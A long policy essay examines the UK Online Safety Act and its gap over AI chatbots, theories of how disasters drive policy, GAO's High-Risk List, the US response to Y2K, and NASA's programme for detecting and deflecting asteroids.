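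Reed Smith reported that 59 percent of the 125 services in Ofcom's survey said they had mostly or fully carried out the Act's requirements. Only 41 percent said they used a type of age check that Ofcom considers potentially effective enough. The services assessed themselves and were not a representative sample, so the true rate of compliance could be quite different.

Evidence on children's experience is less encouraging. In October 2026 Ofcom reported that most children still said they had seen harmful content online within a four-week period. It found no significant change in the nine months after the child safety duties began, and called this "concerning". Nine months is a short time, and the measure could miss a fall in how much harmful content children saw, because it covers only whether they saw any. Still, the number of fines and new age checks is not evidence that children are safer.

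The same difficulty arose with X (formerly Twitter). In May 2026 X promised to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average. Its first quarterly figures met that target, but Ofcom was still concerned about whether X was taking the illegal posts down.

### Free expression, privacy and small sites

Critics of the Act, including the Open Rights Group's *Online Safety Act* guide, are concerned about its effect on the freedoms of users and internet businesses. A company risks a large fine for leaving up an illegal post but usually loses little by deleting a lawful one. Automatic filters make this worse. Suppose one post in 1,000 is illegal, and a filter catches 95 percent of illegal posts but wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful ones. Out of a million posts, it will catch 950 illegal ones and flag 9,990 lawful ones. (These figures are invented, and matching known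 images makes far fewer mistakes than judging new ones.)

The Act partly addresses this objection. Companies must give particular weight to free expression and privacy when they design safety measures, and since changes made in 2022 they have no general duty to remove legal content for adults. Ofcom's codes also call for human review of some automatic matches. Companies still have an incentive to delete too much, however, and a user whose lawful post is removed has to complain to the company first.

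Age checks also require people to prove who they are or let software estimate their age from their face. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that had handled appeals about age. Supporters of age checks reply that having none also does harm. 5Rights Foundation's *The Online Safety Act* (2025) cites a finding that 27 percent of children have seen pornography by the age of 11. A check that confirms only that someone is over 18, and keeps no copy of the document, would reduce the risk to privacy, but users would have to trust the company to do this.

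Small sites have fewer staff to handle the rules. In December 2024 the founder of a London cycling forum announced that it would close because of the legal risk, although volunteers later stepped in to keep it going. Ofcom responded that the duties depend on a service's size and risk, and that a small, low-risk forum needs only basic measures. Ofcom probably enforces the rules that way, but a volunteer still has to read the guidance and write a risk assessment. Exempting all small sites would create another gap, since some of the most harmful forums have few users.

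### The chatbot gap

The Act defines its scope by type of service, and ministers introduced the bill eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a statement on 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained how the definitions apply to AI chatbots.

| What the chatbot does | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Lets users share its output with other users of the service | Shared content is covered like any other post |
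| Searches several websites or databases to answer | Covered as a search service |
| Can generate pornography | Must use highly effective age checks |
| None of these | Not covered |

The Act may not cover everything that a regulated chatbot produces. If the chatbot creates an illegal image for one user without searching the internet, the duties on illegal content generally do not apply unless other users can see the image.

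Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed this boundary. In late 2025 people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Grok was available within X, where its images spread as posts, and as a separate app. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. It could investigate the images on X but not the creation of illegal images in the separate app.

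By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. In October, after X fixed a flaw in its age checks for pornography, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision.

Legislators had been slow to notice the gap. One member of the House of Lords admitted that he had missed it and feared that the regulator might have too, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. He described a test in which campaigners posing as a 13-year-old got advice about self-harm from ChatGPT within minutes. Ofcom had in fact written to companies about generative AI in late 2024, as Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* records, but although it could explain the limits of its mandate, it could not extend them.

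On 16 February 2026 the government promised to bring the remaining chatbots under the duties on illegal content. In March the Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but ministers preferred to extend Ofcom's existing regime, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, followed the ministers' approach by allowing them to amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and with AI services that people use to commit serious crimes. The Act also makes it an offence to supply tools for creating fake intimate images.

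Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) points out that the new law only lays the groundwork for regulating chatbots, because ministers must still write the duties. The power to do so lets them close gaps without waiting for another Act or a general AI regulator. But it is broad, and Parliament usually scrutinises such regulations less than a bill. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reported that, under the proposed version, ministers could change any part of the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal material that AI produces.

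The power also concerns illegal content and crime, but a chatbot may tell a child things that are harmful and legal. A second law of April 2026, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, allows ministers to restrict children's access to particular online services or features, and the government had consulted on applying such limits to chatbots. In October, Ofcom decided not to recommend adding chatbot content to the Online Safety Act's list of material harmful to children, because new legislation might deal with it. The next month, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported that children were more likely than adults to use chatbots, and that about two-thirds of adults used them.

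In the meantime, Ofcom has relied partly on persuasion. After talks with Ofcom, Grok's owner, now called SpaceXAI, blocked the standalone Grok app from producing images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped British users from making or viewing pornography with the app's image generator. Ofcom can enforce age checks for pornography, but until ministers extend the Act, it has no equivalent power to make a standalone chatbot refuse to create other illegal images.

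## How disasters and audits bring neglected hazards to notice

Perrin and Woods proposed a duty of care for social media companies before most people in Britain had heard of Molly Russell, whose death showed the public why one might be needed. Political scientists have studied how such events draw attention to existing proposals. Auditors can also find neglected hazards, ideally before anyone gets hurt.

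### Kingdon's three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three processes, or "streams", that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem because of statistics, a crisis or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The political stream consists of the public mood, elections and pressure from interest groups.

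Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet in a "policy window", which usually closes quickly. Kingdon gave an important role to policy entrepreneurs, people who spend time, money or reputation promoting a favoured solution and attach it to whatever problem is getting attention.

In early 2001 a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a catastrophic attack on American soil and proposed a new homeland security agency. A congressman introduced a bill that March, but it made no progress. After the September attacks, Congress took 14 months to create a larger version of the agency, the Department of Homeland Security. Congress could act quickly because the proposal was ready. But the proposal mainly combined border, coastguard and emergency agencies, so it did little to address the division between the CIA and the FBI.

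### Which disasters change policy

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, mainly to a particular place or group. In his definition, the public and policymakers also learn about the event at almost the same time, so officials have little chance to prepare their own account first.

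Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on his book, he models how much attention a disaster gets using media coverage, deaths and damage, the size of the affected area, how many people speak out, and their attitude to existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes because earthquake policy involves more political argument.

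In congressional testimony on earthquakes, witnesses talked mostly about disaster relief when they were discussing a specific earthquake, and otherwise mostly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which Congress had created in 1977 to fund research and safer building. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mostly about relief whether or not they were discussing a specific hurricane. An organised group of scientists and engineers kept working on preventing earthquake damage between disasters and had proposals ready when one struck. Hurricanes had no comparable group, although they did much more damage in most years.

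Oil spills caused highly visible harm, and committed advocates campaigned against them. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for spills. Television showed oil-covered birds and otters, environmental groups demanded action, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990 without a dissenting vote. The physical harm from the Three Mile Island accident, by contrast, was invisible and disputed. Opponents of nuclear power presented the accident as proof of danger, while supporters pointed out that the reactor's containment had worked. Regulators changed many of their own rules, but Congress passed no comparable law.

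These cases suggest that a disaster is most likely to change policy when people can see the harm and broadly agree on its cause, and when an organised group already has a workable proposal. The comparison covers only four hazards in one country, and they differ in many other ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of advocacy. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that the effects of focusing events vary by period and field.

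Attention may also produce less reform than it seems to. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland looks for evidence of learning in changes to how people understand a problem and what governments do about it. He questions the common assumption that a government has learned something because an official inquiry lists lessons.

### Do voters reward prevention?

If voters reward politicians only for help after a disaster, politicians have little reason to pay for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters do this, using the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly every county, they combined election results with data on disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness over the three years before each election. Relief included payments for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness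 included flood control, emergency planning and work to make buildings safer.

Their statistical model controlled for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election. Increasing relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party. On average, each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

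Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with about $49.4 million less damage in the next cycle, or about $7.37 for each dollar spent. Preparedness continues to reduce damage in later years, though by less as projects age. After accounting for these later benefits and for what the money could have earned elsewhere, they valued a dollar of preparedness at about $15.

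The $15 figure is uncertain. The published margin of error implies a saving of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar in a single cycle. The $15 figure is also an average for past projects, and the government may already have funded the best ones. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15 for the total saving. Even the low end would justify more spending on preparedness than the American government chose. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

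Voters may have been responding more to personal payments than to whether help came before or after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra found that only relief paid directly to individuals and businesses won votes. Grants for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness spending did. Nearly all preparedness spending also went to shared benefits, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that paid them directly.

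Election results are also an imperfect guide to what voters want, because people cannot reward a president for a new flood wall they have never heard of, even if they value it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, therefore asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and running another survey in 2023. When respondents had to choose, 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). A majority wanted more spending on prevention even when it required a trade-off such as higher taxes.

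Survey respondents can support prevention without giving anything up, and the 2021 respondents were not a random sample. But Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. In the one case where they could find earlier polling, the vote closely matched the poll. They cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this may not publicise their work on prevention, so voters never learn about it and cannot reward it.

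The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely notice it. Voters are probably even less likely to notice it when a hazard is unowned, because no agency has the job of telling them about it. Gilens and colleagues also asked about natural disasters and disease, which people know from experience or the news. Their results may not apply to hazards that have never caused a disaster.

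### Remedies shaped by the last disaster

Reforms that follow a disaster tend to fit that disaster too closely. The best-known rule in the Oil Pollution Act required tankers to have double hulls, which addressed accidents like the *Exxon Valdez* spill but not blowouts on the seabed. When the Macondo well blew out in 2010, the law still generally capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, excluding cleanup costs, though BP agreed to pay far more.

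Attention to one hazard can also reduce spending on another. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on natural disaster preparedness, excluding firefighter grants, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, less than a year before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. They attribute the fall to the government's new focus on terrorism.

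Reorganisation is attractive after a disaster because leaders can announce it quickly and the public can see it. Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and the department then took away much of FEMA's preparedness work. Hurricanes had played little part in that decision, but the move disrupted the agency responsible for responding to them. After Katrina, Congress returned most of the preparedness work to FEMA.

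A reorganisation can also leave out the less visible changes that an investigation recommended. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, for example, the government split the old agency but never created the independent safety regulator that the spill commission wanted.

Public interest also fades. In a 1972 article, the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public becomes alarmed by a problem and enthusiastic about solving it, then realises how much a solution would cost and loses interest. The White House created its first global health security directorate after an Ebola epidemic and merged it into another directorate less than two years before COVID-19.

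Rare hazards are the most likely to be neglected. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, an official with a 30-year career has about a 74 percent chance of never seeing one. During that career, the official must defend the prevention budget against programmes whose results are visible every year.

Reforms last longer when they create something that does not depend on continued public attention, such as a legal duty, a source of fees or a group of specialists. The earthquake program had its own statute and a profession with reasons to defend it. Disasters can settle arguments about whether a danger is real and create support for laws that opponents had blocked, but only after people have suffered.

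### GAO's High-Risk List

Auditors can flag a hazard before it causes a disaster. GAO began its High-Risk List in 1990 with 14 federal activities and now updates it every two years, at the start of each new Congress. Under GAO's published criteria, a problem can qualify if it threatens public health or safety, national security, economic growth or citizens' rights, or if at least $1 billion is at risk. GAO considers what the agency is already doing about a problem before adding it to the list.

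GAO removes an activity from the list when it meets five criteria. The responsible leaders must be committed to fixing the problem, have enough people and money, follow a plan that addresses its causes, monitor their results and demonstrate progress. GAO rates each criterion as met, partially met or not met. The criteria cover some parts of ownership, especially resources, but none is specifically about whether any agency has the legal authority to act. When the law is the obstacle, GAO can ask Congress to change it.

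GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) lists 38 high-risk areas, of which only federal disaster assistance is new. GAO noted that more than 30 federal entities share responsibility for disaster recovery. Ten areas had improved since 2023 and three had worsened. Listing an area does not guarantee a quick solution, since Medicare and the Pentagon's weapons purchases have been on the list since 1990. According to GAO's *High Risk List*, work on high-risk areas has saved nearly $759 billion, an average of $40 billion a year.

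### Listing dates and dates of harm

Comparing the dates of four listings with the dates of the harm they concerned is a rough test of whether the list gives early warning. The Year 2000 problem (Y2K) was the danger that older software would misread dates from 1 January 2000 onward.

| Problem | Date of listing | Main harm or deadline | Timing of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | February 1997 | 1 January 2000 | Almost three years before |
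| Sharing information about terrorism | January 2005 | September 2001 | More than three years after |
| Financial regulation | January 2009 | September 2008 | Four months after |
| Leadership in public health emergencies | January 2022 | Early 2020 | About two years after |

GAO added the National Flood Insurance Program to its High-Risk List in March 2006, seven months after Hurricane Katrina, and the management of federal oil and gas in February 2011, ten months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Of the listings discussed here, only Y2K's came before the event, and Y2K was unusual because everyone knew its date in advance.

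GAO has also listed some risks before a major failure. It listed the security of federal computer systems in 1997, long before hackers stole the records of more than 21 million people from the government's personnel office in a breach discovered in 2015. In January 2003 it listed the creation of the Department of Homeland Security, before the department opened. These examples are not a representative sample, and the computer security case shows that an early listing may not prevent harm.

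GAO's individual reports have a better record than its High-Risk List. Its May 1994 report *Financial Derivatives* warned that insurers' and securities firms' derivatives businesses had little federal oversight, and that the failure of a large dealer could lead to a publicly funded rescue. AIG Financial Products was one of these businesses. GAO asked Congress to close the gap, but in 2000 Congress chose to keep most of the market unregulated. GAO did not add financial regulation to the list until after AIG's rescue.

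The same delay occurred with public health. When GAO added the health department's leadership of emergencies to its high-risk list in January 2022, it had been documenting weaknesses there for more than a decade. GAO normally makes additions at the start of a Congress, as Government Executive pointed out, but it made this one halfway through. It already had much of the evidence before the pandemic and could have listed the problem then. GAO may have waited because it uses the list to get attention from Congress and the White House, which are more likely to respond after a disaster. If so, the list has some of the same weakness as policymaking driven by disasters.

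Listing can still keep attention on a problem after news coverage fades. GAO kept terrorism information sharing on the list for 12 years and removed it in 2017, after the agencies had met all five criteria. But GAO cannot force anyone to act, and its many warnings compete for attention. FedScoop reported that GAO made 1,800 new recommendations in 2025, and that the agency faced White House attacks and trouble over its budget.

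### Audits that start from existing programmes

Congress required GAO to report yearly on duplication, overlap and fragmentation, and the reports began in 2011. By March 2026, Congress and federal agencies had fully or partly addressed 77 percent of the 2,148 items in these reports. GAO estimates the financial benefits at $774.3 billion, which it calls a rough figure. Its largest example is $169.8 billion from tighter spending limits on state experiments with Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The $774.3 billion probably includes some savings that GAO also credits to its High-Risk List, so adding the two totals would probably count those savings twice.

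Congress has been slower than the agencies. As of February 2026, it had not fully dealt with 82 matters. Members had recently introduced bills on 30 of them, but no bill that would fully resolve any of these had become law. This delay especially affects unowned hazards, because only Congress can give an agency new legal powers.

GAO looks at more than money, and it expected measurable financial benefits from only 182 of the 610 items still open. Some of its work concerns unclear responsibility. For example, it recommended that agencies formally define their roles in managing the national stockpile of medical supplies. But its auditors usually start with existing programmes, so they are less likely to notice a hazard that no programme covers.

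A complete inventory of federal programmes would help auditors find two agencies doing the same work, but it would not show them a problem that nobody works on. Federal law has required such an inventory since 2011, and by January 2025 the government's website covered more than 2,600 programmes. In March 2026 GAO found that the inventory did not fully address 13 of 20 legal requirements, and it still left out defence and foreign aid.

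Auditors could instead start with a list of hazards and ask which agency must watch each one, what it can order people to do, what resources it has and who would hold it accountable. This would be harder than comparing budgets, because someone would have to decide which hazards belong on the list, including some that have never caused serious harm. Auditors would also need to test the answers. Britain had named its health department as the lead for pandemics, but an auditor who checked only whether a lead had been named would have missed that the department lacked power over schools, prisons and care homes.

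### GAO's work on AI

Most of GAO's recent AI reports cover the government's own use of AI. One reviewed the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, which brings together officials from across the department. The council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. It had no charter setting out its members' duties, and only three of the ten posts in the division that runs it were filled in February 2026. The Pentagon accepted GAO's advice to write a charter and address the vacancies.

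GAO also asked Congress to consider requiring the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations. The first was to specify which parts of the department are responsible for what when they collaborate on AI. The second was to assign responsibility for identifying the department's AI workforce and set a timetable for that work. Both recommendations concern ownership only within one department.

Other reviews in 2026 found similar weaknesses. Expert advisers to GAO identified ten privacy challenges in using AI, but guidance from the White House budget office fully addressed only two (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). Four large agencies were not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI systems (Biometric Update, *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*). The Small Business Administration published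 its first list of AI uses in March 2026, although a 2022 law had required agencies to publish such lists every year. GAO told it to define who was responsible for the reporting (FedScoop, *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*).

GAO has also examined some risks outside government offices, including how AI might endanger critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. In December 2024 it reviewed federal agencies' first assessments of this risk and found that none had fully measured both how likely the harms were and how serious they would be. Each sector already had a lead agency, so GAO could direct its criticism at the Department of Homeland Security's guidance to those agencies. It is harder to audit a danger that crosses sectors or comes from an AI developer that no agency supervises.

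GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes assessing the risks of AI and the effectiveness of the rules that govern its use, according to FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*. The plan also covers national security risks from hostile uses of AI and from autonomous systems. GAO intends to make it easier to hire AI specialists for this work.

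## Y2K and asteroids, two hazards given owners before the harm

President Clinton put one official in charge of the US response to the Year 2000 problem in February 1998, a year after GAO had added it to the High-Risk List and almost two years before the deadline. Later in 1998, NASA committed to finding nearly all the asteroids large enough to cause a global disaster, although none had hit Earth in recorded history.

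### The two-digit fault

Programmers in the 1960s often stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive and they did not expect their programs to last. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had written such programs and told Congress he was "one of the culprits" (Thomas, 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*).

Suppose a program pays a pension from age 65 and calculates age by subtracting the last two digits of the birth year from the last two digits of the current year. For a woman born in 1935, it calculates 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999 and correctly pays nothing. In 2000, it calculates 00 − 35 = −35. Depending on how the programmer wrote the next step, it might reject her claim, stop with an error, or ignore the minus sign and treat her as 35.

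Programmers can fix the problem by storing all four digits of the year, so that 2000 − 1935 = 65. They can also keep two digits and add a rule, called windowing, that treats 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Windowing is quicker because the stored data stay the same. But this rule would fail in 2030, and two systems with different cut-off years can misread each other's dates.

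Some systems failed before 2000. In 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota was invited to join a class for four-year-olds, because a system using two-digit years calculated her age as 92 − 88. In 1997 Chrysler tested one of its factories by setting the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, and no one could enter or leave.

The work was difficult because there was so much code. The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions, had more than 50 million lines to check. After each repair, staff had to test the program, then its links with their other systems, and then those with other organisations.

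### The President's Council

Social Security noticed the Y2K problem in 1989 because its calculations extended years ahead. Other agencies started much later. In May 1997, only 21 percent of the critical systems at the 24 major departments and agencies were ready, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had urged President Clinton to appoint an aide to lead the work. Representative Stephen Horn had been calling for a Y2K czar for more than two years, according to Washington Technology's *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry* (1998).

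Clinton's executive order *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998) created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. Its chairman, John Koskinen, had previously overseen management at the White House budget office. He held the rank of assistant to the president, and he and the budget office's director reported jointly to Clinton at least every quarter. Each department had to send a representative senior enough to commit its resources.

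The order gave Koskinen few formal powers. He could ask agencies for staff and information, but the budget office judged the agencies' requests for money. A Senate committee regretted in its February 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, that House suggestions to give the Council more authority had not been adopted.

Koskinen kept a small staff and worked mainly through other organisations. Independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve, which usually resist White House coordination, agreed to join the Council. Its members identified 25 areas outside the federal government, from electricity to water treatment, where computer failures could seriously harm the country. In each area they asked national trade associations to form a working group with a federal agency. Koskinen recalled in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons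 for the Pandemic* (2020) that many associations replied that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but never organised operations.

He also relied on embarrassment. He invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting, expecting any governor without one to appoint one quickly. When the budget office put six agencies, including the Defense Department, in its lowest category for progress, he began attending their monthly management meetings. He wanted them to put Y2K ahead of other computer work, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998). Congress helped by delaying parts of a tax reform that would have occupied IRS programmers.

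Horn's House subcommittee published report cards grading the agencies. The Energy Department reported that such visible measures got its senior managers' attention.

Lawyers warned companies that sharing information about their problems with competitors could break antitrust law, and that they could be sued if anything they said proved wrong. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith and eased some of the antitrust concerns. Koskinen thought there was no time for the usual hearings and debate, so he needed a bill that no member of Congress objected to, and he got one. Afterwards, several large telephone companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and leaders of the electricity industry held regional conferences on the faults they had found.

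By December 1999 the budget office counted 99.9 percent of the government's critical systems as ready. Up to 200 people staffed the Council's information centre, which operated around the clock over the New Year. The Council closed at the end of March 2000, after watching for problems on 29 February, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). (Some programs did not recognise 2000 as a leap year.)

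### Costs and failures

The federal government spent about $8.5 billion on Y2K, up from an early estimate of under $3 billion. The whole country spent about $100 billion, according to the Commerce Department. Koskinen thought the world had spent about $200 billion, while a *Newsweek* journalist put the figure at $500 billion. No one agreed on how to count the cost, and some of the money bought new computers that organisations would soon have needed anyway.

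The failures were small. The Pentagon could not at first process information from one of its satellite intelligence systems, and did not fully restore the system until 3 January. Equipment that warns of dangerous winds near runways stopped at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. By mid-February, contractors for Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

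### Was the work excessive?

The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the official account before 2000, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italian organisations repaired only critical systems. Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem. Neither Italy nor Eastern Europe suffered serious failures.

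Quiggin also thinks officials could have known better before the deadline. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 35 percent of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, when many systems began to handle dates in 2000, and the other 65 percent during 2000. By that estimate, there should have been about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. But no one had reported a critical system failure in 1999, which implied that there would be none in 2000 either. He concludes that most organisations should have adopted "fix on failure", repairing systems when they went wrong.

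Defenders of the programme reply that late starters benefited from work done elsewhere. In the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen gave the example of lifts, which engineers had tested for about a year before establishing that they would keep running, so a country that began in 1999 could ignore them. Many poorer countries also ran their power and telephone systems on older analogue equipment that did not use dates. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that big companies in Italy and Spain had worked on the problem even though their governments were less visible.

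*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives further reasons, including that many organisations abroad turned their computers' clocks back and left the permanent repair for later. The committee also suspected that many failures went unreported, since no company or country gained by admitting them. On the website of the UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

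These replies explain why Italy escaped, but they do not show that the United States needed to spend $100 billion. If late starters could do the work more cheaply, some American organisations could perhaps have waited too. The largest could not, since banks and federal agencies had worked on their systems for years and were still repairing them in 1999. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 percent of its systems would have stopped without repairs.

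The absence of critical failures in 1999 is also weaker evidence than Quiggin suggests, because many organisations had already repaired the programs that handled dates furthest in the future. But more than 70 percent of companies surveyed before the deadline said they had already experienced Y2K faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. This suggests companies could often repair faults quickly once they appeared.

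The excess was probably greatest in the search for faulty chips inside machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 suggested 0.001 percent. Koskinen estimated that the world had 30 to 50 billion chips. With 30 billion, the earlier forecast implies at least 600 million failures and the later figure about 300,000. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. About three of those had a Y2K fault, but Kraft had to test the controllers to find them.

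In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told colleagues that the data needed to predict the outcome did not exist. Early testing therefore had some value even when it found nothing. Repairing the main financial and government systems was almost certainly worthwhile, but much of the later checking of equipment and small systems probably was not. Quiggin complains that neither the Australian nor the American government did a cost-benefit study afterwards, so nobody knows how much of the money was spent on each kind of work.

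Both sides recognise the incentive to overspend. Koskinen pointed out that no company head could excuse a failure in January 2000 by citing the money saved. Quiggin thinks the nature of the problem encouraged large institutions to do too much. In Buzbee's regulatory commons, agencies do too little because they share the blame. Y2K managers had the opposite incentive, because each would be blamed for a failure but not for an unnecessary test.

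### How NASA came to search for asteroids

An asteroid passed unexpectedly close to Earth in March 1989, and Congress asked NASA to study how to find others. In 1992 a NASA working group proposed an international network of six telescopes, but governments did not build it. In July 1994 astronomers watched about twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 strike Jupiter and leave dark marks, some larger than Earth. That month the House science committee asked NASA to plan a search for objects more than a kilometre wide.

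In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of these objects within ten years and opened a programme office at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. It reached the goal by 2011, a few years late.

Scientists can estimate how often asteroids of each size hit Earth by counting craters on the Moon and asteroids in the sky. If a one-kilometre asteroid hits every 500,000 years and kills a billion people, the average is 2,000 deaths a year. These are round figures, and the death toll is especially uncertain. In 2009 NASA was spending about $4 million a year on the search. None of the large asteroids it has found is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years, so the search alone removed most of the estimated danger for this century.

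Smaller asteroids can still destroy a city or devastate a region. In December 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. The law gave NASA a clear duty, but Congress did not fund a new survey. NASA reported in 2007 that it could not carry one out within its existing budget.

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia. The blast damaged thousands of buildings and injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. No telescope detected the asteroid beforehand, because it approached from the direction of the Sun. It was also far too small to be a target of the search that Congress had ordered.

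NASA's spending on near-Earth objects had begun to rise before Chelyabinsk, partly because the Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid. It reached about $40 million in 2014, ten times the 2009 level, but NASA's management had not kept up. In September 2014 its inspector general described the effort as a loosely organised collection of research projects under a single executive, with too little oversight and no established milestones. NASA had found only about 10 percent of asteroids 140 metres or larger, and the inspector general expected it to miss the 2020 deadline.

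In January 2016 NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which took charge of the agency's searches for near-Earth objects, its warnings about them and its work with other agencies on a response. The same executive, Lindley Johnson, led the office with the new title of planetary defense officer.

The claim that governments dealt with asteroids without waiting for an event is only partly true. Shoemaker-Levy 9 and Chelyabinsk were focusing events that drew attention to the danger, although the comet harmed nobody on Earth and Chelyabinsk killed no one.

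### The survey, DART and 2024 YR4

By 2025 astronomers had found roughly 11,000 of an estimated 25,000 near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide, or about 45 percent. NASA had missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin.

To speed up the search, NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects the heat of asteroids and can look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground. Earlier versions lost out on funding to missions to study planets. NASA made the telescope a planetary defence project in 2019, but in 2022 the White House proposed a deep cut to its budget for the following year, and the launch slipped by about two years. NASA plans to launch it between September 2027 and June 2028, at a total project cost of about $1.2 billion. The telescope should find two-thirds of the missing asteroids in five years. It may need ten years or more to bring the total to 90 percent,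 which would put NASA almost two decades behind the deadline in the law.

NASA has done better at showing that it can move an asteroid. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Each orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the collision shortened that by about 33 minutes. NASA's minimum for success was a change of 73 seconds. The effect was so large because the impact threw rock into space, and the recoil pushed Dimorphos harder than the spacecraft alone could have.

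The collision changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimetres a second, so an early start matters. Over 25 years, that change adds up to about 2,100 kilometres. For an asteroid orbiting the Sun, the push also changes how long each orbit takes, which roughly triples the shift to about 6,400 kilometres, the radius of Earth. With only five years' warning, the same push would shift the asteroid by about 1,300 kilometres, and it could still hit.

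Asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered in December 2024, tested the warning system. Early observations gave it a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The asteroid was about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city. When the probability passed 1 percent in January 2025, the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories that NASA helps coordinate, issued its first formal notice of a possible impact. The estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell almost to zero within a week.

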